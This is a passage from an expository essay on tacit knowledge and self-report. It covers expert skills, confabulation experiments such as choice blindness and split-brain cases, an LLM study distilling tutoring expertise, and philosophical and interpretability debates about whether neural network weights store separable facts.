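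Zoltan Dienes and others have therefore asked people how confident they are in their judgments. In several experiments, people judged strings better than chance even when they said they were guessing. Such people may know that TPXV is wrong without knowing that they know it. The strength of this evidence depends on what people mean by "guessing", since a cautious person may use the word for a weak hunch.

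Brain injuries provide another kind of evidence. In 1992 Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire found that patients with amnesia classified strings about as well as other people, though they were much worse at recognising the strings they had studied. The patients therefore seem unlikely to have relied entirely on ordinary memory for the examples. Shanks and St. John set data from amnesic patients aside because researchers had hardly tested what the patients were aware of while they were learning. It is reasonable to ask for such tests, but setting the data aside leaves the patients' success unexplained.

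Several commentators on Newell and Shanks accepted the criticism of the tests but not the broader conclusion. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, called scepticism about unconscious processes unwarranted. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agreed that nobody had shown a significant role for an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but worried that readers would infer that unconscious influences never occur. Sher and Winkielman (2014) asked instead whether what a person can do may differ from what she can report about it, and argued that the way the mind is built makes such gaps likely. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell noted that many other commentators had further supported their view.

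The critics seem right that the classic experiments don't show people unconsciously working out abstract rules. Their case against tacit knowledge itself is weaker, because knowledge can be conscious and still hard to put into words, as with Polanyi's skier. Someone who recognises TX when she sees it may still leave it out of any unprompted account of what she knows.

### What surgeons leave out

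Skills learned in laboratory experiments are limited compared with real ones, because people acquire them in an hour and then forget them. Specialists spend years on their skills and often have to teach them, so they have more to say about them and more practice at saying it, but they still leave out a great deal.

In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They compared what the surgeons taught with a list of 46 items they had compiled from detailed interviews with experts. On average, the surgeons left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions on the list.

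In a 2012 study, Richard Clark and colleagues asked trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt (a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing) into a damaged femoral artery. Surgeons who described the procedure without help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Omitted decisions are probably harder for trainees to pick up by watching than omitted actions, because trainees can't see what a surgeon is deciding.

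Both groups of researchers compiled their lists using cognitive task analysis, a structured way of interviewing experts. The interviewer goes through the task step by step and keeps asking what the expert is looking for, what the alternatives are and how she chooses between them. This recovers much of what experts leave out. In Sullivan's interviews, experts described 44% of the items unprompted and 66% once the interviewer probed.

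These figures come from very few surgeons. Every item got onto the list because at least one surgeon could state it, so the studies measure knowledge that experts don't mention and can't measure knowledge that no expert could put into words. People sometimes wrongly quote the 70% as the share of expertise that can't be stated. Surgeons may leave out a step because they no longer notice themselves doing it, or because it seems too obvious to mention. Collins would have counted the second case as relational tacit knowledge.

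### Telling a cockerel from a hen

Chick sexing was long a favourite example of a skill that people could not explain. Egg farms want only hens, so hatcheries employ people to separate the sexes on the day the chicks hatch. A good sexer looks at each chick's vent for less than half a second, sorts about a thousand chicks an hour, and gets more than 98% of them right. Learning to do this well reportedly took years.

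Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar studied chick sexing in 1987. They interviewed a sexer with decades of experience and examined photographs to see what distinguished the sexes. In most cases the difference was in a small structure that bulged outwards in males and was flat or sunken in females. They wrote a one-page instruction sheet showing where to look and what shape to look for. Novices who had judged about 60% of a set of 18 photographs correctly got 84% right after reading the sheet. Professional sexers who saw the same photographs averaged 72%.

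A beginner could learn the cue on the sheet in a minute or so, and many of the judgements depend on it, but the novices had not become chick sexers. The set of photographs included rare and difficult specimens, and a still photograph leaves out whatever professionals learn by handling a live bird and seeing it move. Professionals also have to expose the structure on a struggling chick and decide almost instantly, and they would not keep the job if they were right only 84% of the time.

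In 1986, sexers could do the job but could not give newcomers a rule that worked, and newcomers seemed to need long practice. An observer could easily have concluded that nobody could ever state the cue, but the same facts were equally consistent with a cue that nobody had yet described well. Before calling a cue unstatable, somebody should at least question the experts in detail and compare the cases they treat differently.

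Unlike Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle, the sheet of instructions helped beginners, because they could already tell a bulge from a hollow and only needed to know where to look.

### A language model that explains the experts

Biederman and Shiffrar needed an expert, photographs and some insight to find their rule. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to automate this work. They used a model to infer what experts know from what they do, then tested whether the model's account helped novices.

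The skill was responding to a child's mistake in mathematics. The researchers had 700 excerpts from online tutoring sessions with pupils in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with the novice tutor's actual reply and the reply that an expert teacher said she would have given. Earlier researchers had used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors and had turned their answers into a three-step guide. This guide represented what experts can say about their own skill.

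Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the excerpts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they had it write guides without seeing any excerpts, and guides based on the excerpts but limited to three steps. They then recruited people with no experience of mathematics tutoring, gave each one of the guides or none, and asked them to reply to five mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers measured how far the average fell short of the expert's score for the same mistake.

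| Guidance given to novices | Average shortfall from experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Model's guide, written without excerpts | 0.48 |
| Model's guide from excerpts, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Model's guide from excerpts, any number of steps | −0.09 |

The model's unrestricted guide did significantly better than every other condition and beat the interview guide by about half a point. Each figure in the table is uncertain by roughly 0.7 either way, so the last row doesn't show that these novices equalled or surpassed the experts.

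The researchers also gave the guides to GPT-4o itself and had it reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen before. Again the unrestricted guide produced the best replies, 0.25 points above the interview guide and 0.28 above the guide written without excerpts. Seeing what experts did therefore added to what the model already knew about tutoring. The quality of the replies became high and stable only with larger samples of excerpts rather than a handful. The findings mostly held with two Claude models from 2025, but the guides written by Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, were no better than no guidance.

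Novices who used the model's guide mainly learned to be nicer. They gained 0.82 points in caring over people who had the interview guide, but no significant amount in usefulness. The model's second step told them to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60% of their replies opened with a phrase such as "Good try". The interview guide listed encouragement only as one option in two lists of ten. At least some of the difference therefore reflects how the guides were laid out, since the four experts had said that encouragement matters and it could have been moved to the top of the interview guide.

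When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a college's general tips on correcting students politely in any subject, its replies scored about as well overall as when it had the guide drawn from expert tutors. The experts' guide led to replies that scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness, while the general tips led to more caring ones. The difference in usefulness is the study's best evidence that the model had extracted something specific to teaching mathematics.

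The scoring limits how much we can learn about expert knowledge from these results. With the unrestricted guide, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.68 points higher than those of the experts whose knowledge the guide was supposed to contain. Either the model understood the skill better than people who practise it, or the scores measure something other than expertise, such as politeness. Eight experienced human tutors ranked a sample of replies in broadly the same order as GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.71), but they agreed with it less about usefulness (0.54). No child read the replies, so nobody knows which would have helped a child learn.

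The results also don't show that the guide describes how experts think. Quine's schoolboys could speak alike while following different rules, and a guide can likewise lead to expert-sounding replies through steps that no expert follows. This difference may not matter to a school that wants to train tutors, but it should matter to someone who wants to know why a particular expert gave a particular answer. A model that studies hundreds of her answers could produce a helpful manual and still be wrong about her reasons.

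## When people explain their choices, do they report or guess?

Some of the explanations people give for their choices and feelings are confabulations, which they invent but sincerely believe. When asked why they took a job or dislike a colleague, people rarely struggle to answer, and they usually sound as if they are describing something they observed in themselves.

Doctors know confabulation as a symptom of memory disorders. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says that he is married and has four children, but he thinks the wedding was four months ago, when it was thirty years ago. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he replies that they are adopted, which is untrue. Henry is filling a gap in his memory with something plausible, not lying.

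Bortolotti defines confabulation by its lack of supporting evidence, because a person can make up an explanation that happens to be true. So researchers cannot tell a report from a guess just by checking whether the explanation is correct.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people explain themselves largely by guessing. In their best-known study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

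Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly lead anyone to decide that way, rather than remembering how they decided. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may have asked herself why people enjoy parties, then checked that her worst enemies weren't there. Most people believe that fabric affects the quality of stockings, but hardly anyone believes that position does.

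This account also predicts that people will blame plausible causes that did nothing. In another of the studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

The stockings study is open to other readings. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Bortolotti imagines a shopper who chooses the right-hand pair because its position makes it look brightest to her. Her explanation, that she chose it for its brightness, is true, although her belief that it is the brightest pair is false. Another shopper might take "why?" as a request to justify her choice rather than to say what caused it. Bortolotti still thinks confabulation is the most plausible reading.

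Newell and Shanks objected that people probably did not decide by position. Shoppers may look along the row from left to right and keep the latest pair unless it is worse than the one before. That would excuse them for denying that position mattered, but not for praising the fabric, since the true explanation would be that they saw no difference and took the last pair.

A more recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately observe herself comparing stockings without knowing what swayed her choice. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what her choice was based on.

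### The observer test

If people explain their choices by applying shared theories, an outsider who knows those theories should explain the choices equally well. The observer test compares a person's self-report with the guess of an outsider who has the same evidence but no inside view. If the person is more accurate, she may have privileged access, which is knowledge of her own states that an outsider could not work out from that evidence.

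Nisbett and Wilson describe such a test, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file mentioned that she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each of these five details had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file said how they would expect such details to affect their ratings.

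| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but observers were just as accurate (0.98). For the other qualities, both groups were wrong in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers now apply this standard to language models too.

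Their data fall short of their standard. Each correlation compares only five averages, one for each detail. The "real effects" are differences between groups of readers who saw different files, so a woman who said the coffee made no difference to her may have been right about herself.

### Explaining a choice you did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals confabulating. An experimenter showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, he handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

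People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure was at most 26% even when it included people who said later that they had noticed. They noticed no more of the swaps when the two faces looked less alike. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that follow-up interviews confirmed that people had really missed the swaps and were not just afraid to mention something odd.

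People who didn't notice that the photographs had been swapped explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These explanations must be confabulations. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph before them looked solemn, so some trace of the real reason had survived.

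Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. The explanations people gave after a swap were as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones they gave in trials without a swap, so a listener can't use fluency or confidence to tell the two kinds apart. The researchers noted that, on a radical reading, this casts suspicion on the explanations from trials without a swap as well. That reading goes too far, because the resemblance doesn't show that most of those explanations are also made up.

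The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers who had chosen between two jams or two teas detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. But these choices have few consequences, and people have little reason to remember them carefully. The experiments show that people can invent reasons when the evidence in front of them misleads them about what they chose. They are weaker evidence of how people explain a choice they remember correctly.

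### The shovel and the chicken shed

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, each half receives only the pictures that appear on the opposite side of the patient's view, and in most patients only the left half can speak. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient they called P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right, then asked him to point to related pictures.

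Experimenters showed a chicken claw to a split-brain patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The experimenters knew that the shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which was speaking, had not seen any snow. Gazzaniga came to believe that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does.

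This case is unusually clear evidence that a person can have no access to the cause of his action and still explain it immediately, without noticing that anything is missing. But surgery had cut the route by which the information would normally have reached speech, so the case doesn't show how often people with intact brains do the same. P.S. was also right about the chicken, which shows that a single answer can mix a true report with an invention.

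### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the most influential reply to Nisbett and Wilson. They held that people can accurately report what they are attending to at that moment. In the think-aloud method, a person says whatever passes through her mind as she works, without trying to explain it. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 might say "four times 36, 144", then "twenty times 36, 720", then "864". A researcher can check these steps against the person's errors and the time she takes.

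A person who is asked afterwards why she did something has to remember what she was attending to, and if she never attended to the true cause, she can only infer it. Asking people to explain themselves can also change how they think. In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud hardly affected how well people did a task, although it often slowed them down. Asking people to explain their thoughts as they worked tended to improve their performance, which suggests that explaining adds thoughts they would not otherwise have had.

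Norman Maier's 1931 experiment illustrates the limits of both explaining a choice afterwards and thinking aloud. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, people typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he questioned them persistently. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help, but all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Thinking aloud might have recorded when the idea arrived, but probably not what prompted it.

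The two sides of this debate were closer than Hurlburt (1990) suggests in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, which treats the debate as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and often know the intermediate results of their thinking. They denied that people observe the process that leads from one result to the next.

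They also admitted choosing many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. In their defence, they said their own predictions about which influences would matter had been no better than their participants' reports. This shows that everyone's theories about such influences are poor, but not that the situations were typical. Testing people only on causes they have no reason to notice can reveal a real weakness, but it can't show how accurately people usually explain their choices.

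### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ordinary kind of choice. About 300 Americans in each of three studies made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options by nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

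The textbook way to make such a choice is to give each feature a weight, multiply each home's score on that feature by the weight, and add the results. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen totals 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555. One that scores 0.3 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen totals 0.225 + 0.20 = 0.425, so you would choose the first.

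Many people use shortcuts. They may decide by one feature alone, give equal weight to every feature they care about, or note which home is better on each feature and ignore by how much. The researchers fitted mathematical models of these methods to each person's choices to find the method and weights that matched best. This gave them an independent standard for judging whether people's reports were accurate. Only 40% of people used the textbook method. Earlier research had assumed that everybody did, and so probably underestimated how well people knew how they made their choices.

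Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each feature, read descriptions of the three shortcuts, and said whether they had used each one.

| Choices | Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | Named the fully correct method |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 47% |

Random guessing would have picked the right method one time in six, so people did two to three times better than chance. The weights were easiest to report for people who had used only one feature, who made up about half of those choosing homes. Excluding these people, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

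Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three of them guessed as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The scientists predicted almost exactly how many people would name the correct method.

People could have reported accurately by inferring their weights and method from the 100 choices they had just made. To test this, the researchers paired people from the first home study and the film study with observers, who saw all of their partner's choices and reported the partner's weights and method. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but the choosers had not. The choosers' correlations were still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and the choosers were 24% to 35% more likely to name the correct method.

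This test is harder than the one with the job applicant, where observers had only a short description to go on. Even with this kind of control, people showed a good deal of awareness in choices like these. Nisbett and Wilson had asked for such controls in studies of reported weights, and had suggested that little or no awareness might remain once researchers used them.

It is less certain that the choosers were more accurate because they had observed the process. A woman who has always hated noise can report that traffic mattered to her choice of home without having noticed herself weighing it. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such private knowledge and found none. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. But neither check rules out knowledge of one's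 own tastes. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed asking people both before and after they choose how much each factor matters to them. This would help, because only a report made afterwards could reflect how the person made the choice. Morris and colleagues suggest altering people's decisions with subtle visual cues and testing whether they can report the change.

The task also made reporting easier than it is in daily life, because participants chose homes from a nine-row table that labeled every influence the researchers asked about. Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not explain most of the difference. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

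### Failures of attention

This variation may exist because some people were paying more attention to their own thoughts. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) compares this to a famous experiment in which people watching a ball game failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it, though they could have if they had attended to it. People may miss some steps in their own thinking because their attention is elsewhere, and training might help them notice. Such steps would belong to the third grade of reportability, available only after training or with an outside reader.

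Morris proposes testing whether training helps people report what influences them, using effects that psychologists already understand, such as people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. People usually deny that familiarity has influenced them and credit some feature of the thing itself. An experimenter would train some people to attend to their thoughts, perhaps through meditation or guided interviews, and check whether they reported the influence more accurately than untrained people.

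It is hard to show that training improved people's access to the causes of their choices rather than just giving them a better theory. One safeguard is to train observers the same way and see whether they improve as much. Another is to use exceptions that nobody would guess. For example, repetition doesn't increase liking when all the showings of an item come one after another, so a person with real access should report that familiarity played no part in that case.

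So far, the evidence that training gives people insight into their choices is weak. In one experiment that Morris cites, people showed less choice blindness (failing to notice that the face they chose had been swapped for another) after a guided interview about how they had chosen. But spending half an hour going over the choice could also have helped them remember the face and notice the swap, without giving them any insight into their decision. Morris calls the evidence suggestive at best, and he doesn't expect training to reveal low-level processes such as those behind depth perception.

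### What people report well and badly

People report most accurately on what they were attending to as they decided, including the steps of a calculation and, judging by the 2025 study, how much they cared about the features in front of them. They are less reliable about how they combined those features, since more than half of the people in that study got some part of their method wrong.

People explain their choices least accurately when they are influenced by something that seems irrelevant. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. They asked participants about this in every way they could think of, but the participants persistently denied that the other people had affected them. People also can't report how they remember things. When someone is asked for her mother's maiden name, it simply comes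 to her, and she can't say how she retrieved it.

A correct report may also come from somewhere other than introspection. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, with some accuracy, how they weigh evidence in their professional judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were repeating rules they had learned in training. Such a report would be enough for a client who only wants to know how the judgement was made, but it would mislead her if the expert had departed from the rules without noticing.

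Most of these errors are about how or why people reached an answer, not about the answer itself. The shopper who is wrong about why she picked the right-hand stockings is still right that she prefers them. Choice blindness is more troubling because people accepted a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier as the one they had chosen.

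## Do a neural network's weights hold anything that could be stated?

When a shopper gives a false reason for choosing a pair of stockings, a better-informed observer might still name the real cause. Some philosophers have doubted that anyone could do the same for a neural network. Networks often store what they learn as a distributed representation, in which each item uses many weights and each weight serves many items. If nothing in the weights belongs to one fact rather than another, neither the system nor an observer could truthfully say which fact an answer rests on.

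### Two facts in two weights

A very small network shows how distributed storage works. It takes in two numbers, multiplies the first by one weight and the second by another, and adds the results. Suppose it has to store two facts: the input (1, 1) gives 3, and the input (1, −1) gives 1. The weights (2, 1) store both:

- (1, 1) gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3
- (1, −1) gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

Neither weight corresponds to just one of the facts, because changing either weight changes both answers. Raising the first from 2 to 3 makes the answers 4 and 2, and lowering the second from 1 to 0 makes them both 2.

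This network cannot learn a third fact, that (1, 0) gives 4, and still keep the first two. Its present weights give 2. Raising the first weight to 4 corrects this, but then (1, 1) gives 5 and (1, −1) gives 3, so both old answers are now wrong. No other pair of weights fits all three facts. The input (1, 0) lies halfway between the other two, so a network this simple must give it the answer halfway between theirs, which is 2 when those answers are right.

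Larger networks have more room, but new information can still interfere with old. Robert French and Nick Chater wrote in 2002 that this typically happens in a common kind of distributed network, sometimes severely. They reduced the damage by training the network on each new item together with an approximate record of what it had learned before.

The first two facts don't interfere with each other because their inputs are perpendicular: if you multiply them number by number and add, you get 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. This also means that the weights can be split in a useful way:

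(2, 1) = (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

The part (1.5, 1.5) gives 3 for the first input and 0 for the second, while the part (0.5, −0.5) gives 0 and 1. Each part therefore holds exactly one fact, so subtracting (1.5, 1.5) from the weights removes the first fact and leaves the second. Someone who inspected the weights one at a time would have missed this division.

### More features than dimensions

Networks also save activations by using the same ones for several features. A feature is anything a network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French or is about football. Suppose a network has only one number for these two features. It can add 1 for French and subtract 1 for football, and later steps can treat a positive number as French and a negative one as football. This fails when a text about football is in French, because the two signals cancel to 0, as if the text were neither.

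Researchers use the term superposition for this arrangement, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (the separate numbers it uses to represent them). It works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most texts, so two seldom appear together. Two numbers allow at most two perpendicular directions, but hundreds of numbers allow a great many that are nearly perpendicular, so a large network can track far more features than it has numbers, with only slight interference. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks in 2022.

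A single unit in a neural network may respond to several unrelated things, so a list of what each unit responds to would be a poor description of what the network represents.

### An argument against separate beliefs

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a radical conclusion from distributed storage. They began with how people ordinarily think about beliefs. People think a single belief can be lost on its own, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They also think particular beliefs lead to particular conclusions. In the paper's example, a butler suspected of a crime tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either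 belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did.

Ramsey and colleagues used the term "propositional modularity" for the view that beliefs are separate states, each with a meaning, that can cause a conclusion on one occasion and have no effect on another.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. The input for each statement was a string of sixteen ones and zeros. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. Each answer drew on many weights, each of which helped with many statements. They concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network's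 knowledge that dogs have fur had played a part in a given answer.

They also trained a second network on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, which stores each fact as its own labelled entry, this would add one entry. The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the fact about fish. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but they had nothing in common that a scientist could identify as that belief.

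*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from networks that there are no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues held that if human memory works like their network, then beliefs do not exist, any more than phlogiston does (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off). They took no position on whether human memory does work like that.

### What the critics replied

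Some critics suggested that a network's belief that dogs have fur is the activation pattern it produces when given that statement. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep beliefs, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, for years without using them, but a network has an activation pattern only while it is processing something. Others proposed that the belief is the network's lasting tendency to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues could see no way for one such tendency to contribute to an answer while another did not, because all of them depend on the same weights.

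Paul Smolensky, whose account of networks Ramsey and colleagues relied on, offered a way to keep talking about rules and beliefs without finding them in the weights. *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987) places networks at a lower level of description than conscious rules. It compares older models of the mind to classical mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate over a wider range. According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), Smolensky's view is that a theory written as rules fits an idealised subset of what a network does, but the network does not behave that way because it knows the rules, even tacitly. "Clouseau believes the hotel is closed" could then be a good summary of how Clouseau tends to act. This account keeps belief as a description of behaviour but not as a cause of it, so it does not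 help somebody who asks for the grounds of an answer, since they are asking what caused it.

Bogdan (1993) argued in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* that common sense assumes no particular design of the mind. He saw talk of beliefs as a social practice for recording and sharing information about one another, so discoveries about networks could hardly refute it. That may be true of much everyday talk, but it fits the Clouseau example less well, since asking which clue he used presumes that at least one of them made a difference.

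The most damaging objection to Ramsey and colleagues' argument is that a trained network might store facts separately in a way that casual inspection doesn't reveal. A computer may likewise scatter the pieces of a sentence across its memory so that nobody can see where the sentence is, yet an engineer who knows the system can erase it and leave other sentences intact. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that finding such a hidden code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but said their critics had to show that one was likely.

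The two-weight network has a hidden code of this kind. Each of its weights serves both facts, yet removing one part of the weights erases only one fact. So even if every weight serves many facts, it doesn't follow that no part of the network stands for one fact. Their own network may not split as neatly, because its inputs overlap heavily. The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share their entire first half.

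Their network may not have stored sixteen separate facts. It judged "Cats have legs" true and "Cats have scales" false without having seen either sentence in training, so it had apparently picked up something about how cats resemble dogs. If its weights hold anything that could be stated, a general rule of that sort is a better candidate than a list of sixteen sentences.

### One cause behind many answers

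In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks*, the philosopher Martin Davies (1990) asked what it would take for a network to know a rule that nobody had written into it. He required more than behaving as the rule describes, but less than a written rule that the system looks up. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out Davies's three conditions using a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

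- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must mean something. Here they are sentences and the names of cities.
- *Causal systematicity.* All the cases that the rule covers must share one cause inside the system. Whether the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", the same component must produce "Paris". A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers and fail this condition.
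- *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that the rule covers must share some property that brings this common cause into play, as a word on an index card tells a clerk which drawer to open.

Causal systematicity is the main condition, and it can be tested. If one component produces all the network's answers about the Eiffel Tower, changing it should change all of them, but if the network has memorised each prompt separately, changing one answer will leave the others unchanged. This test answers Quine's worry that the Danish schoolboys' speech alone could not reveal which grammar guided them.

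Davies thought that networks with distributed representations do not meet the condition of syntactic structure. In the networks he had in mind, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Because the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing guarantees that they all activate the same causal mechanism.

Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar activations, and she argues that this similarity can substitute for an identical pattern because it leads the model to process similar inputs in similar ways. Davies's objection is even weaker for a single word, since a language model normally starts with the same list of numbers for a token wherever it appears and adds the context later. Different wordings of the same question are harder cases, where similar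 activations make a shared cause plausible but don't establish it. Budding therefore relies on experiments that changed something inside a model.

Davies uses "tacit" in a different sense from the one used so far. He applies it to a rule that operates inside a system although no part of the system spells it out, whether or not the system can state it. A language model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris may be tacit in this sense, even though the model can readily state it when asked.

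### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In the best-known of these experiments, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked in 2022 for where a language model stores a single fact. As Budding describes it, they gave a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations until it stopped answering "Paris". They then restored the original activations bit by bit to see which brought the answer back. The activations that mattered most were in the middle layers, in the part of each layer that works on one position at a time, without attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that this part acts like a lookup table, with a pattern for the subject as the key and the subject's properties as the entry.

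They tested this by changing the entry. Their method calculates a small adjustment to one set of weights so that the pattern for the Eiffel Tower produces a different city. The two-weight network shows roughly how such an edit can work. Adding (1, 1) to its weights makes them (3, 2), which changes the answer for (1, 1) from 3 to 5. The answer for (1, −1) is still 1, but the edit unintentionally changes the answer for (1, 0), which overlaps with the edited input, from 2 to 3.

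After an edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that someone walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Edits usually carried over to reworded prompts and left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding considers this compelling but preliminary evidence that the edited component is a common cause of the kind Davies required. In her doctoral thesis later in 2025, *What do language models know when they know language?*, she evaluated two methods of intervening on models and found such evidence for at least one of them.

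In 2023, however, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits worked about equally well in places other than those where the search had located the fact. A successful edit shows that a change at that spot is enough to alter the answer, but the original fact may be elsewhere or spread over several layers.

This weakens the case for Davies's condition more than Budding allows. The edit inserts a new association with the tower's name, which is a common cause of the altered answers, but the old answers may not have had a single cause. The experiments do show that different wordings pass through some shared stage of processing, because otherwise one edit could not have changed the answers to all of them.

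### Splitting weights into working parts

Since 2025, researchers have been looking for a model's parts without first choosing a fact. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains why. Methods that study activations can show what was active on a given text and what it did, but they do not give one agreed way to divide the model into reusable mechanisms. If training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

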